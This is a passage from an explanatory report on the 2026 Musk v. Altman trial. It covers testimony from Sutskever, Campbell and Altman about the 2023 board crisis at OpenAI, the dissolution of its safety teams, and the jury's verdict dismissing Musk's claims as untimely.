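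Ilya Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including creating safe AGI. This again makes dishonesty a safety problem, though not one tied to a particular product. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) put the value of Sutskever's stake in OpenAI at about $7bn. He had a great deal to lose by damaging the company, which makes his criticism of Altman more believable, although he now runs a competitor.

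Sutskever said he changed sides to try to save OpenAI from destruction. In his deposition he had also confirmed the staff letter's claim that Toner told executives, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. He disagreed with her. He also described a brief discussion, the weekend after the firing, of a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered Toner as the director who supported it most, but he did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The episode shows that at least some directors were willing to give up OpenAI's independence, but not why they had fired Altman a day or two earlier.

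Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI but had no part in the board's decision, said she had seen the company shift from research towards commercial products. She worried that the directors who replaced Toner and McCauley had less experience of safety. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI, and the team responsible for keeping future systems under human control. Jan Leike, joint head of the second team, had resigned that May, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This supports the account of a conflict between safety and commerce at OpenAI after the crisis, but it provides little evidence of the directors' motives in 2023.

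Campbell still signed the staff letter. According to a news report carried by Sarkariforms, she feared that without Altman the employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. So at least one of the 700 or so signers wanted Altman back for the sake of safety, not faster commercialisation.

Sam Altman denied being dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He attributed the conflict with the board to "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had handled his removal. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported his testimony that "I was not trying to deceive the board." This denies intent but leaves open whether the directors received wrong or incomplete information. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying".

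### The verdict

The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without a ruling on any of this. After two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She dismissed the claims against Altman and OpenAI as untimely, and the related claim against Microsoft failed as a result (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

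Even a verdict on the merits would not have decided whether the board was right to fire Altman. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained that the jurors would have considered whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations and broken their promises to him. They could have ruled for or against Musk regardless of whether they believed Altman's or Toner's account of November 2023. Musk's lawyers reserved the right to appeal, but the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date the deadline passed was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer.
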